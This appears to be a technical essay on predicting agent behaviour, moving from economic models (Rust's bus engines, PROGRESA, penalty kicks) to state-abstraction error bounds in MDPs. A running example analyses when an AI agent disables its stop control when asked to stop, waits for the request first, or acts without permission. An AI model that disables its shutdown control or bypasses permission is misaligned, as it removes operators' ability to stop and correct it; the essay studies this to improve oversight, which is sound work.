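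Replacing an engine cost about 25% more on the newer buses than on those from 1975, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. The fitted model explained this by estimating that he expected monthly maintenance costs to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by only $1.70 on the older ones.

The model also implied that engines in the older group would have averaged 287,892 miles when Zurcher replaced them, but the recorded average was 257,336. Rust counts this as a reasonable match because the gap is less than half the standard deviation of individual replacements. That is a lenient test, because the average of 33 replacements has a standard error of only about 11,400 miles. However, the recorded average is probably too low, because it leaves out five buses that still had their first engines when the records ended, at an average of 337,000 miles.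 Rust had used the same data to fit the model, so this comparison was not a forecast.

Some of the simplifications mattered little. When Rust divided mileage into 175 intervals instead of 90, the estimated chance of replacement at each mileage hardly changed. Other simplifications were more doubtful. In the raw data, a bus that had covered many miles in one month tended to cover many in the next, so mileage alone was not quite the Markov state that the model required. The company also moved old buses to lighter routes, which can postpone a replacement, and the model leaves this option out.

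### Different motives behind the same choices

To test whether Zurcher planned ahead, Rust fitted the model twice, once with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, which gives the future almost full weight, and once with a factor of 0, which describes a manager who considers only the current month. He compared the two fits by log-likelihood, which measures how probable each model makes the observed decisions. A value closer to zero means a better fit.

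| How operating costs depend on mileage | Forward-looking manager | Short-sighted manager |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Cubic curve | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any shape at all | −261.6 | −261.6 |

If costs rise in a straight line, the forward-looking model fits clearly better than the short-sighted one. If the cost curve can take more shapes, this advantage disappears. A short-sighted manager who believes that old engines are very expensive to run makes the same decisions as a patient one who believes that they are slightly more expensive. Rust concludes that one cannot infer the discount factor from choices without knowing something about the form of the costs. He prefers the patient manager because the short-sighted one would need implausibly steep operating costs.

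Even with straight-line costs, the evidence that Zurcher looked ahead is less decisive than it looks. If he were short-sighted, a difference in fit as large as the one found across all 104 buses would have a probability below 0.001. But Rust's tests reject pooling the newer and older buses, and the probabilities for the two separate groups are about 0.03 and 0.05. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrects some discrepancies in the data processing and gets essentially the same probabilities. This confirms the calculation, but the result still depends on the assumed shape of the costs.

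Rust could also talk to Zurcher, who gave him evidence that the maintenance records did not contain. Few engines had run beyond 300,000 miles, so models that fitted the records equally well gave different predictions for higher mileages. In one, the monthly chance of replacement rose sharply, and in another it fell. Rust showed Zurcher the curves and asked which was most like his own practice. Zurcher chose those that leveled off at 7% or 8%, and explained that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage.

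The stop-control example has the same ambiguity. Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and gets a reward of 0.7 for complying with a stop request, while a second has a discount factor of 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.3. Disabling the control is worth 0.643 to the first agent and 0.167 to the second. Both values are below the reward for complying, so both agents work normally until a request arrives and then comply, and their logs fit the same rule. Now suppose a better tool raises the chance of finishing on each turn from 0.2 to 0.3. Disabling the control becomes worth 0.730 to the first agent and 0.231 to the second. The first agent now disables the control, because 0.730 exceeds its reward of 0.7, while the second still complies.

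Zurcher's two possible motives would also lead to different responses to a change in price. When the parts for an engine cost $4,343, as they did for the older buses, the patient and the short-sighted manager would buy the same number of engines per year. If the price fell, the short-sighted manager would buy many more, and if it rose, many fewer. The patient manager's purchases would change less. Since the price had hardly changed during the period, the purchase records could not show which response to expect.

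### When the policy changes

Robert Lucas objected more generally to forecasts of this kind in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists fitted a relation to past data and used it to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas argued that people's choices depend partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy can change the relation.

The best-known case concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. As long as everyone expects 2% inflation, the data fit the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. A government that trusts this line would raise inflation to 6% and expect unemployment to fall to 3%. But once people come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. The line stopped holding because the government acted on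 it, which changed the expectations it depended on.

When its developers make the control tamper-proof, the stop-control agent changes its behavior for the same reason: its old rule was the best response to the old control.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what limits them, then work out how they would choose under the new policy. Economists call this a structural model. It works only if the wants and limits stay the same when the policy changes, which is another bridging assumption. Structural models have not always forecast better than simpler ones. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) used data from before 1982 to predict how many workers at one firm would retire when it offered a bonus for leaving, and the forward-looking model predicted this more accurately than a purely statistical one. Keane and Wolpin (1997) forecast the later careers of young men, and the structural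 model did better for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs.

### A subsidy that no family had yet received

Mexico's PROGRESA program allowed a harder test. Starting in 1997, it gave poor families money, including a monthly payment for each child who attended school regularly. The payments ranged from 70 pesos in third grade to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in ninth grade. To evaluate the program, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to a control group.

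Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the effect of the school subsidy payments without using any data on families that had received them. The work was published in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. School was free, so they could not use differences in fees to estimate how families respond to its price. They could instead use differences in the wages that children could earn when not at school.

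A little algebra shows why wages are enough in a simple case. Suppose a family has an income of y and one child, who could earn w. Let s be 1 if the child goes to school and 0 if the child works. Without a subsidy, the family can spend y + w(1 − s). With a subsidy of b for attending, it can spend

y + w(1 − s) + bs = (y + b) + (w − b)(1 − s)

The right-hand side is what an unsubsidized family could spend if it had b more income and its child could earn b less. If both kinds of family have the same tastes, they will make the same choice. Researchers can therefore predict how a subsidized family would behave from the choices of unsubsidized families with different incomes and child wages. In a later review, *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin (2023) use the same algebra for a welfare benefit.

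The full model is much larger. Each year a couple decides whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. Parents look ahead to the end of the mother's life, assumed to come at age 59, and each couple belongs to one of three types that value schooling differently. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to 1,362 landless households in the control villages and, using data from before the payments began, 1,949 in the other villages. They then added the subsidy to the family's budget, solved the model again, and compared the results with the experiment.

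| Children aged 12 to 15 | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Attendance with the subsidy, actual | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Effect of the subsidy, predicted | 6.4 to 10.1 points | 7.7 to 10.8 points |
| Effect of the subsidy, in the experiment | 7.9 to 11.5 points | 3.1 to 6.8 points |

The table gives ranges because Todd and Wolpin predicted the effect for three groups of families and estimated the experimental effect in three ways. The prediction is good for girls. For boys, predicted attendance with the subsidy is within one percentage point of actual attendance, but the predicted effect is too large because the model underestimated attendance without the subsidy. It predicted 68.8% for boys in the control villages in 1998, while 72.5% attended. Comparing only the first two rows would miss this error in the effect, which a government needs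 to know when it decides whether to pay the subsidy.

The largest errors were for boys aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school and were behind for their age. The model predicted that the subsidy would raise their attendance by 14 to 19 points, and the experiment showed a rise of 1 to 6. The subsidized group included only 96 such boys, so the experimental figure is uncertain. Todd and Wolpin note that across all families, including those with land, the program had about the same effect on boys as on girls. The model's errors for boys may therefore be smaller than they appear in the table.

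Keeping some data out of the fitting is meant to stop modelers from adjusting a model until it matches the result it is supposed to predict. Todd and Wolpin write in their review that a modeler who does this must develop the whole model on the remaining data. They cite a numerical example by Schorfheide and Wolpin in which a policymaker does best by withholding half of the sample and giving modelers only the subsidized group or only the control group. The PROGRESA test was not blind, however, because Todd had already co-written an evaluation of the program's effects. McFadden's team, by contrast, made its forecast before there was any ridership to measure.

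Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2012) provide some independent support. They modeled the same program differently, with a separate decision for each child and no decisions about births. Both models imply that moving the payments from the early grades, which nearly all children attend anyway, to later ones would keep more older children in school. This is the kind of agreement Levins wanted, since the models differ on a doubtful assumption. But both use the PROGRESA data and assume that families plan ahead, so their agreement does not test the data or that shared assumption.

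### Two games

Commuters and Mexican parents could be modeled one household at a time. In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the other player does, so the modeler also has to assume something about what each player expects the other to do.

In a soccer penalty kick, the ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches. The kicker scored this often:

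| | Keeper dives to the kicker's less natural side | Keeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the less natural side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

If a kicker always chose the natural side, keepers would soon learn to dive there. In game theory, the kicker should mix the two sides so that the chance of scoring is the same whichever way the keeper dives. If p is the share of kicks to the less natural side, then 58.3p + 92.9(1 − p) = 95.0p + 69.9(1 − p), which gives p = 38.5%. The same reasoning predicts that keepers will dive to that side 42.0% of the time. The actual shares were 40.0% for kickers and 42.3% for keepers.

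The scoring rates come from the same penalties as the shares, so this is not a forecast of new matches. But the theory has no parameters that could be adjusted to improve the fit. A guess of 50% would have missed by 10 points for kickers and by almost 8 for keepers. Palacios-Huerta also found no pattern from one kick to the next that an opponent could exploit, whereas people in laboratory games often switch sides too regularly.

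The centipede game is a famous case of a failed forecast. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), McKelvey and Palfrey had pairs of students take turns over two piles of money, which started at 40 cents and 10 cents. On each turn, a player could either take the larger pile, which left the smaller one to the other player and ended the game, or pass, which doubled both piles. The short version had four turns, and if both players always passed, the first got $6.40 and the second $1.60.

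Backward induction solves such a game from the end. On the last turn, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so that player takes. The first player foresees this and takes $1.60 on the turn before, since passing would leave only 80 cents. The same argument applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should take 40 cents at once. In the experiments, the first player did this in only 37 of 662 games. Both players passed every time in 23 games, and the rest ended in between.

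Students who moved first had good reason to pass. In the four-turn game, about 38% of second players took the pile on their first turn. A first player who passed, planning to take the pile on the game's third turn, could expect 0.38 × $0.20 + 0.62 × $1.60, or about $1.07. That is about 67 cents more than the player would have earned by taking the money at once, the choice predicted by backward induction. The prediction failed because it depends on both players caring only about money and each being certain that the other will reason the same way to the end.

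McKelvey and Palfrey accounted for most of the behavior with a model in which players make mistakes and about 5% of them are altruists who always pass. Even a selfish player then has a reason to pass early, because the other player may be an altruist or may mistake the selfish player for one. A small change in what players believe about each other leads to a very different outcome. It is unclear whether experienced players follow the original prediction. In 2009, Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that chess grandmasters took the money on the first turn, but when Levitt, List and Sadoff ran the game with chess players in 2011, even grandmasters did not.

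### What the successful forecasts had in common

The successful cases do not all meet the conditions that people often use to explain them. Those conditions are that the modelers fitted the model to the right agents, tested it on fresh data, predicted only a modest change, and studied people who had learned from experience.

| Case | Fitted to the same kind of agent | Tested on unused data | Change from the fitted situation | Experience of the agents |
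|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | Yes, in advance | A new option with familiar features | Daily travel, but none on BART |
| Bus engines | Yes, the same person | No | None | More than 20 years |
| School subsidy | Yes | Yes, but not blind | A new payment, comparable to lower child wages | Few chances to correct a mistake |
| Penalty kicks | Yes | No, but nothing to adjust | None | Professional careers with quick feedback |
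| Centipede game | No, motives and beliefs assumed | Yes | An unfamiliar game | A few rounds |

Only the first condition holds for all four successes, and the centipede prediction does not meet it. Experience with quick feedback plausibly helps, but parents deciding about school had little of it. It also matters what people get feedback on. A predictable penalty taker soon learns from the goalkeepers that he is predictable, while a student who passes in the centipede game often earns more by doing so.

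In the two cases that tested a real change, the modelers could express the new change in terms of things that had already varied. BART was a different combination of minutes and dollars, and a subsidy was like a lower wage for children combined with a higher family income. In the failures, the relevant factor had not varied, so nobody could have estimated the effect of a second bus color from a city where every bus was red, or the effect of higher expected inflation from years when expectations stayed at 2%.

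Developers are in a fairly good position to predict how a coding agent will react to longer tasks, since its existing tasks vary in length. They may have no comparable variation to help them predict what it will do with a permission that no earlier version had. A new training run can also change the agent's dispositions, and then data from the earlier agent may not support even the prediction about longer tasks.

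These cases were not chosen at random, so they are a poor guide to how often such forecasts succeed. McFadden's forecast and the spectrum auctions are famous largely because the predictions were right, while the centipede game is famous because the result was so far from the theory.

In surveys, ordinary forecasts did much worse. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) describes a study of 27 rail projects in which passenger forecasts were too high by 106% on average, nine in ten were overestimates, and accuracy had not improved in 30 years. According to Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*, Don Pickrell found in 1989 that forecasts for ten federally funded rail projects in the United States were too high by an average of 65%. By the same measure, the official BART forecast was about 142% too high, which was worse than average but not an extreme outlier.

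These surveys do not measure how well models like McFadden's perform, because they mix many methods, and some of the forecasters had an interest in getting the project built. Measuring a method's success rate requires recording its forecasts before the outcomes are known and then checking all of them. Developers of AI agents could do this easily by writing down what their model predicts about an agent's next version before running it.

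## Merging states: when dropped details change the prediction

Rust's bus model lost little by treating nearby mileages as one state, but ignoring a bus's recent use was more doubtful. Computer scientists have worked out when merging states leaves a model's predictions unchanged, and how large the errors can be otherwise.

### Merging without error

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each detailed state s to a merged state φ(s). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the model no longer distinguishes between s₁ and s₂. To build an MDP from the merged states, the modeler also has to give each detailed state a weight w(s), so that the weights within each merged state add up to 1. Abel defines the merged rewards and transition probabilities as weighted averages:

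R̄(x, a) = Σₛ w(s) R(s, a)

P̄(x′ | x, a) = Σₛ w(s) P(x′ | s, a)

Here x is a merged state, and the sums run over the detailed states in it. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in s, and P(x′ | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s to any detailed state in x′.

The weights make no difference if the states in each group are bisimilar, meaning that for every action they have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group. Abel gives the example of an agent walking down an empty hallway toward an exit at the far end. Its distance from the side walls affects neither its progress nor its reward, so a hallway 10 squares wide and 50 long needs 50 states instead of 500.

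In the stop-control table, *finished* and *stopped* are bisimilar, because both lead only to themselves and give no further reward. Merging them leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but an operator can then no longer tell from a task's final state whether the agent finished it. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) introduced an algorithm that can avoid this problem. It starts from any grouping of the states and splits the groups only as far as needed to make the states in each one equivalent. A modeler who cares about the difference between *finished* and *stopped* can put them in separate groups at the start, and the algorithm will keep them apart.

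### Five rules for merging

Exact bisimulation is rare, and some differences between states don't affect which action is best. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five rules for merging states, each allowing more merging than the last. The rules use action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Any grouping that satisfies one rule in the table also satisfies all the rules below it.

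| Rule | What merged states must have in common | Is the merged model's optimal policy always optimal in the detailed environment? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards and transition probabilities between groups, for every action (bisimulation) | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | The value of every action, under every policy that treats merged states alike | Yes |
| φ_Q* | The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
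| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Yes |
| φ_π* | The best action | No |

A small example shows why the fifth rule can fail. Suppose a coding agent can write tests for a patch, for a reward of −0.1, or skip them, for a reward of 0. Either way, the best next action is to submit the patch, which is worth 0.9 with tests and 0.3 without. With a discount factor of 0.9, writing tests is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71, and skipping them is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The fifth rule lets a modeler merge "patch with tests" and "patch without tests" because submitting is best in both. The merged state has a single value, so writing tests is now worth 0.1 less than skipping them, and the merged model's optimal policy is to skip them. The fourth rule forbids this merger because submitting is worth more with tests than without.

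The guarantee for the other four rules covers only optimal behavior. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) describes a grid in which the agent can also raise a color number, for a penalty that grows with the current number. Raising it is never worthwhile, so the fourth rule allows the model to leave out the color. The third rule does not, because the color affects the value of raising it. A model built on the fourth rule will therefore mispredict the penalties for an agent that raises the number by mistake. This matters for trained agents, which may not be optimal.

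Bisimulation requires the environment to respond the same way in both merged states, but the agent may still act differently in them. Suppose some stop requests are polite and others curt, and the wording affects neither the rewards nor what happens next. The two kinds of request are bisimilar, but a language model might comply with one more often than the other. No policy in the merged model can represent this difference, because each policy has only one rule for *stop requested*.

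### How errors add up

Most useful mergers are only approximately right. To measure how far off they are, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define two errors. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between R(s, a) and R̄(φ(s), a) for any state and action. The transition error, written here as ε_P, is the largest value of

Σₓ′ | P(x′ | s, a) − P̄(x′ | φ(s), a) |

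A transition error of 0.01 means that the merged model shifts at most half a percentage point of probability from some outcomes to others, because the sum includes this shift twice, once where the probability is too low and once where it is too high.

Let Q and V be the optimal values in the detailed environment, and Q̄ and V̄ those in the merged model. Let D be the largest difference between Q(s, a) and Q̄(φ(s), a). Both sets of values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

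Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a) = [R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)]
 + γ Σₓ′ [P(x′ | s, a) − P̄(x′ | φ(s), a)] V̄(x′)
 + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − V̄(φ(s′))]

Each of the three terms has a limit:

1. The first term is at most ε_R, by definition.
2. In the second term, every V̄(x′) lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step and no reward is negative. The differences in probability add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every V̄(x′) does not change the sum. If we subtract the midpoint of the range, what remains of each V̄(x′) is at most R_max/(2(1 − γ)) in size. The whole term is therefore at most γ ε_P R_max/(2(1 − γ)).
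3. The third term compares the values of the next states. These can differ by at most D, so the term is at most γD.

Together these limits give

D ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P R_max/(2(1 − γ)) + γD

Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ then gives the bound:

D ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max/(2(1 − γ)²)

The last division is easy to omit. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) leaves it out and bounds the same difference by ε_R + γ ε_P R_max/(2(1 − γ)). A simple case shows that this cannot be right. Suppose γ = 0.99 and two states each lead only to themselves, one with a reward of 0.50 per step and the other with 0.52. Their values are 50 and 52. Merging them with equal weights gives a reward of 0.51 per step and a value of 51, so the model's prediction is off by 1 for each state. The printed bound allows an error of at most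 0.02, because it includes the reward error only once, although the error recurs on every step.

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_R = 0 and ε_P = 0.01, the correct bound is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. No state can be worth more than 100, so shifting half a percentage point of probability can change a value by up to about half the maximum. Omitting the last division by 1 − γ would give a bound of 0.495.

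Errors this large can occur. Suppose a server earns a reward of 1 for every step it runs. One type of server never fails, and the other has a 1% chance per step of failing permanently. The first is worth 100 and the second about 50. A model that merges them with equal weights has a 0.5% chance of failure per step, which makes ε_P exactly 0.01, and values both at about 67. It undervalues the reliable server by about 33, two thirds of what the bound allows.

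### Small errors in value and reversed choices

Suppose action a's value in the merged model is higher than action b's by g, which researchers call the action gap. If each value may be wrong by as much as D, a's may be D too high and b's D too low, so the true difference may be as small as g − 2D. The predicted choice is therefore guaranteed to be right only if g is more than 2D. If D were 49.5 on a scale of 100, g would have to be more than 99.

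In the stop-control example, the general bound allows for values up to 10, since γ is 0.9, but no state in the table is worth more than 0.714. Using half of that range in the second step of the derivation gives D ≤ 0.9 × 0.357 × ε_P/0.1, or about 3.2 ε_P, as long as the merged states have the same expected rewards.

When a stop request arrives, disabling the control is worth 0.643 more than complying. That prediction is safe if D is below 0.321, so the model can misplace up to five percentage points of probability. In the *working* state, waiting for a request is worth only 0.054 more than disabling the control immediately, and that prediction is safe only if the model misplaces less than about 0.4 points. The table therefore gives fairly strong support to the claim that an optimal agent disables the control when asked to stop, but weak support to the claim that it waits for the request.

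Most of the theory concerns how much reward an agent loses by following the merged model's optimal policy in the detailed environment. Jiang and colleagues show that, ignoring errors from limited data, this loss is at most 2/(1 − γ)² × (ε_R + γ ε_P R_max/(2(1 − γ))). With the numbers above, the bound is 9,900 on a scale of 100, so it gives no information about the actual loss.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman's *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2016) proves a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² on the value lost by merging states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε. They point out that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the highest possible value. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this happens at ε = 0.005.

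Even a very tight bound on lost reward would not determine what an agent will do. Suppose complying with a stop request earns a reward of 0.640, while disabling the control earns 0.643. An agent that complies loses only 0.003, so both choices are close to optimal. An engineer who wants a high score can ignore the difference, but it matters to an operator who needs the agent to stop when asked.

### Merged probabilities depend on the agent

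So far the weights have been fixed, but a modeler usually estimates the merged probabilities from records of an agent's behavior. The weights then reflect how often that agent was in each detailed state.

Suppose the model has a single state for "stop requested", but there are two types of machine, x and y. On type x, the agent has broad permissions and an attempt to disable the stop control succeeds 90% of the time. On type y, it succeeds 10% of the time. The old agent is on type x in 80% of cases, so the success rate in its logs is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A new agent prefers different tools and is on type x in only 20% of cases, so its success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. A model fitted to the old agent would predict 74% for the new one, which is badly wrong even though neither type of machine has changed. Lucas found the same problem in economic forecasts, and it arises here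 only because the model merged x and y.

The merged probabilities can also depend on what the agent did earlier. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four states, two actions and deterministic transitions, in which two of the states are merged. If the agent has been choosing actions at random, one of the actions leads from the merged state to a certain other state with probability 0.5. But if the agent has just arrived from that other state, the same action leads back to it with probability 1. The agent can also repeat an action any number of times without leaving the merged state, and then only its position before the repetitions reveals which of the two original states it is in, so merging has turned an MDP into a partially observable one.

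One response is to weight each detailed state by the share of time that a suitable policy spends in it over the long run. Van Roy (2006) finds benefits in this weighting in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*. To predict a new agent, however, we would need that agent's shares, which depend on the behavior we are trying to predict.

Another response is to check whether the old data cover the situations a new agent might get into. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) measures this with a number C, the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often some policy could produce the pair to how often it occurs in the data. In the example, the new agent is on type y in 80% of cases and the old agent in 20%, so C is at least 4 if both try to disable the control equally often. The data needed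 for the paper's guarantees grow in proportion to C. If the old agent was never on type y, C is infinite, and no amount of its data would help. Calculating C for the two kinds of machine requires telling them apart, which the merged records do not allow.

The modeler can also keep a range instead of an average. Abel describes a method by Givan and colleagues that solves a family of MDPs consistent with what the agent knows. In the example, the chance of success could be anything from 10% to 90%. If a failed attempt leaves the agent stopped, trying to disable the control is worth between 0.064 and 0.579. Complying is worth 0, so an optimal agent makes the attempt whatever the mix of machines, though its chance of success could still be anywhere in that range.

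The most thorough solution is to merge only states for which the agent's behavior makes no difference. Allen and colleagues consider full bisimulation too strict for this, because it accounts for policies the agent may never use. They consider a version tied to one policy too weak, because it has to change whenever the policy does. Their own method trains a neural network to compress observations so that one can still tell from the compressed states which action led from one state to the next, and whether one state really followed another. In a six-by-six grid shown only as images, an agent learned as well from the compressed states as from its exact position. The grid is small, so this is modest evidence about larger environments.

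### How much detail to keep

Splitting states reduces the errors from merging but leaves less data for each state. In the analysis by Jiang and colleagues, the error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of observations of the rarest combination of merged state and action. Splitting every state into ten equally common ones therefore slightly more than triples this error. Jiang and colleagues propose using the coarser of two models until there is enough data to show that its action values are inconsistent with the finer model.

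Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, has a related rule for an agent that learns within a simplified model. The paper proves that the error in the values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification itself. While the learning error is larger, extra detail helps little. Once the two errors are about equal, the agent should switch to a finer model.

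To build models of different granularity, Rosas uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how much information one must keep to stay within a given level of error. The method minimizes

information kept about states + λ × information kept about actions + β × average distortion

Distortion is a graded form of bisimulation that measures how much two state-action pairs differ in their rewards and in what happens next. A larger β gives a finer model, while λ sets how strongly the method compresses actions compared with states. In tests on standard control problems with few enough states to list in a table, agents performed close to optimally even after the method had discarded much of the information.

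Rosas averages the distortion over a chosen distribution of situations, because the worst case often takes a lot of computation to calculate. This is a problem for predictions about safety, since rare situations barely affect the average. If stop requests make up one situation in a thousand, a distortion of 0.6 in all of them adds only 0.0006. A method that discards information wherever this adds little to the average distortion may therefore merge *stop requested* with ordinary work. The paper gives conditions under which the average also limits the worst case, but a modeler would have to check them. Alternatively, the modeler can decide in advance which distinctions the model must keep, as Dean and Givan's algorithm allows. The choice of granularity also affects how many goals seem to favor power in the theorems discussed later.

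### What a language-model agent would require

The detailed state of a coding agent includes all the text in its context, the files and programs it can reach, and anything else that can affect the result, such as what the operator is doing. Even a context of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. The agent sees only part of this state, so its history matters too. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends guarantees for merging states to environments that are not MDPs, but someone still has to measure the errors.

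To measure the transition error, a tester could save the agent's whole environment at many moments that the model treats as the same state, then restart each one repeatedly, force the same action, and record which merged state comes next. If an event has a probability of about 10%, detecting a difference of half a percentage point between two saved moments, at two standard errors, takes about 29,000 runs of each. The bound also requires the largest error over all states, and testing a sample can only give a minimum for it. If a tester checks 1,000 randomly chosen moments and finds no large error, as many as 0.3% of moments could still have one, at the usual 95% confidence level. Those could easily include moments when an attacker has planted text to imitate or cancel a stop request.

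Jiang and colleagues point out a similar difficulty even for ordinary MDPs. Estimating the errors directly requires a good model of the detailed environment, and if we had one, we would not need to merge states.

The bound also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. A task with a fixed number of turns doesn't need a discount factor. Suppose the agent takes at most H turns and its total reward is between 0 and 1. If the merged states have the same expected rewards, each turn adds at most ε_P/2 to the error, so the total error is at most H × ε_P/2. With 100 turns and a transition error of 0.01, this is 0.5, again half the reward range. Agents now work on much longer tasks, so a useful bound would require even smaller transition errors.

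The reward error and the action gap are harder to measure because both depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. Developers may know the score they used in training, but the agent may not be pursuing that score when it decides whether to comply. A tester who doesn't know the agent's actual goals cannot calculate how much better one action is than another, and so cannot tell whether the gap is more than twice the error.

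A tester can measure some of this. They can record how often a new agent gets into each kind of situation in a trial run, and use those shares instead of the old agent's. Even without knowing the agent's goals, they can also test whether it treats merged situations alike. The tester takes one saved moment, changes only a detail that the model leaves out, such as the wording of the stop request or the length of the context before it, and counts how often the agent complies. If it complies in 95% of runs with one wording and 60% with another, the model needs a separate state for each wording.

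## Actions, time steps and the edge of the environment

After choosing the states, a modeler has to decide what counts as one action, how long a step lasts, and which parts of the world the agent can change. Errors in these choices are easy to miss, because the model's results don't show when the modeler has left out an action.

### Tokens, tool calls and whole tasks

A language-model agent writes one token at a time, so the finest model treats each token as an action. The state is then the text so far, and each action adds to it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands of 20 tokens. Most of the token choices mean little, but the last token may turn a harmless command into a destructive one. Agent Lightning treats the whole output of one model call as an action, which often amounts to one tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. A still coarser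 model treats a whole task as one action, and the agent chooses only how to approach it.

*Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) provides the standard way to connect these levels. It defines an option, or temporally extended action, by the states in which the agent can start it, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and the probability of ending it in each state. For example, a coding agent can start the option "get the tests to pass" whenever it has code to test. It then edits the code and reruns the tests until they all pass, which ends the option. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step.

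If an option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in s′, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k V(s′) ]

where E is the average over everything that could happen, including how long the option takes. The only new feature is the factor γ^k, which discounts the final state more heavily if the option takes longer.

Adding options to the ordinary actions does not change the value of the best policy, because an option only strings together actions the agent could already take, but replacing the actions with options can change it. Suppose the stop-control example is modeled as one choice per task between two options. The agent can work and comply with any stop request, which is worth 0.541, or disable the control immediately and then work, which is worth 0.643. The optimal agent now disables the control at the start of every task. This coarser model leaves out the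 best policy from the turn-by-turn model, which was to wait for a stop request and only then disable the control. That policy was worth 0.697 and disabled the control in only a third of tasks.

Sutton and colleagues also prove that an agent does at least as well if it can break off an option whenever another choice is worth more. Operators also benefit from being able to interrupt the agent, but a model that treats each task as a single action has no point at which they could do so. A model's actions should therefore be short enough that anyone who might respond to the agent can do so between them. Even a tool call can be too long, since one command can start a script that runs for hours.

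### A discount factor needs a unit of time

How patient an agent is depends on how long its time steps last as well as on its discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on successive rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent looks about 100 steps ahead. That is 100 seconds if a step lasts one second, about four days if a step lasts an hour, and two seconds if each step is one token and the agent writes 50 tokens per second.

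A modeler who divides each step into n shorter ones has to replace γ with γ^(1/n) to keep the agent's preferences the same. Forgetting this can reverse a prediction. In the stop-control example, γ is 0.9 per turn, and the agent disables the control if the reward for complying is below 0.643. Suppose a modeler divides each turn into ten steps and keeps γ at 0.9. The discount per turn becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the threshold falls to 0.097. An agent with a reward of 0.3 for complying disables the control in the first model and complies in the second, although nothing about the agent or its task has changed. The correct discount factor for the shorter steps is about 0.99.

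The unit of time also matters when the agent has to wait for someone. If an operator takes two hours to answer a request for permission, the wait is one step in a model that counts turns, and it reduces the value of what follows by 1% at γ = 0.99. In a model that counts minutes, the wait is 120 steps and the reduction is 70% at the same γ, so an agent that asks for permission in the first model may go ahead without it in the second.

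Developers often train language-model agents without discounting and instead give them a budget of turns or tokens. The budget limits how far ahead it makes sense to plan, so an agent with several days left can take on projects that would be pointless for one with ten minutes left.

### Herdsmen who cannot talk

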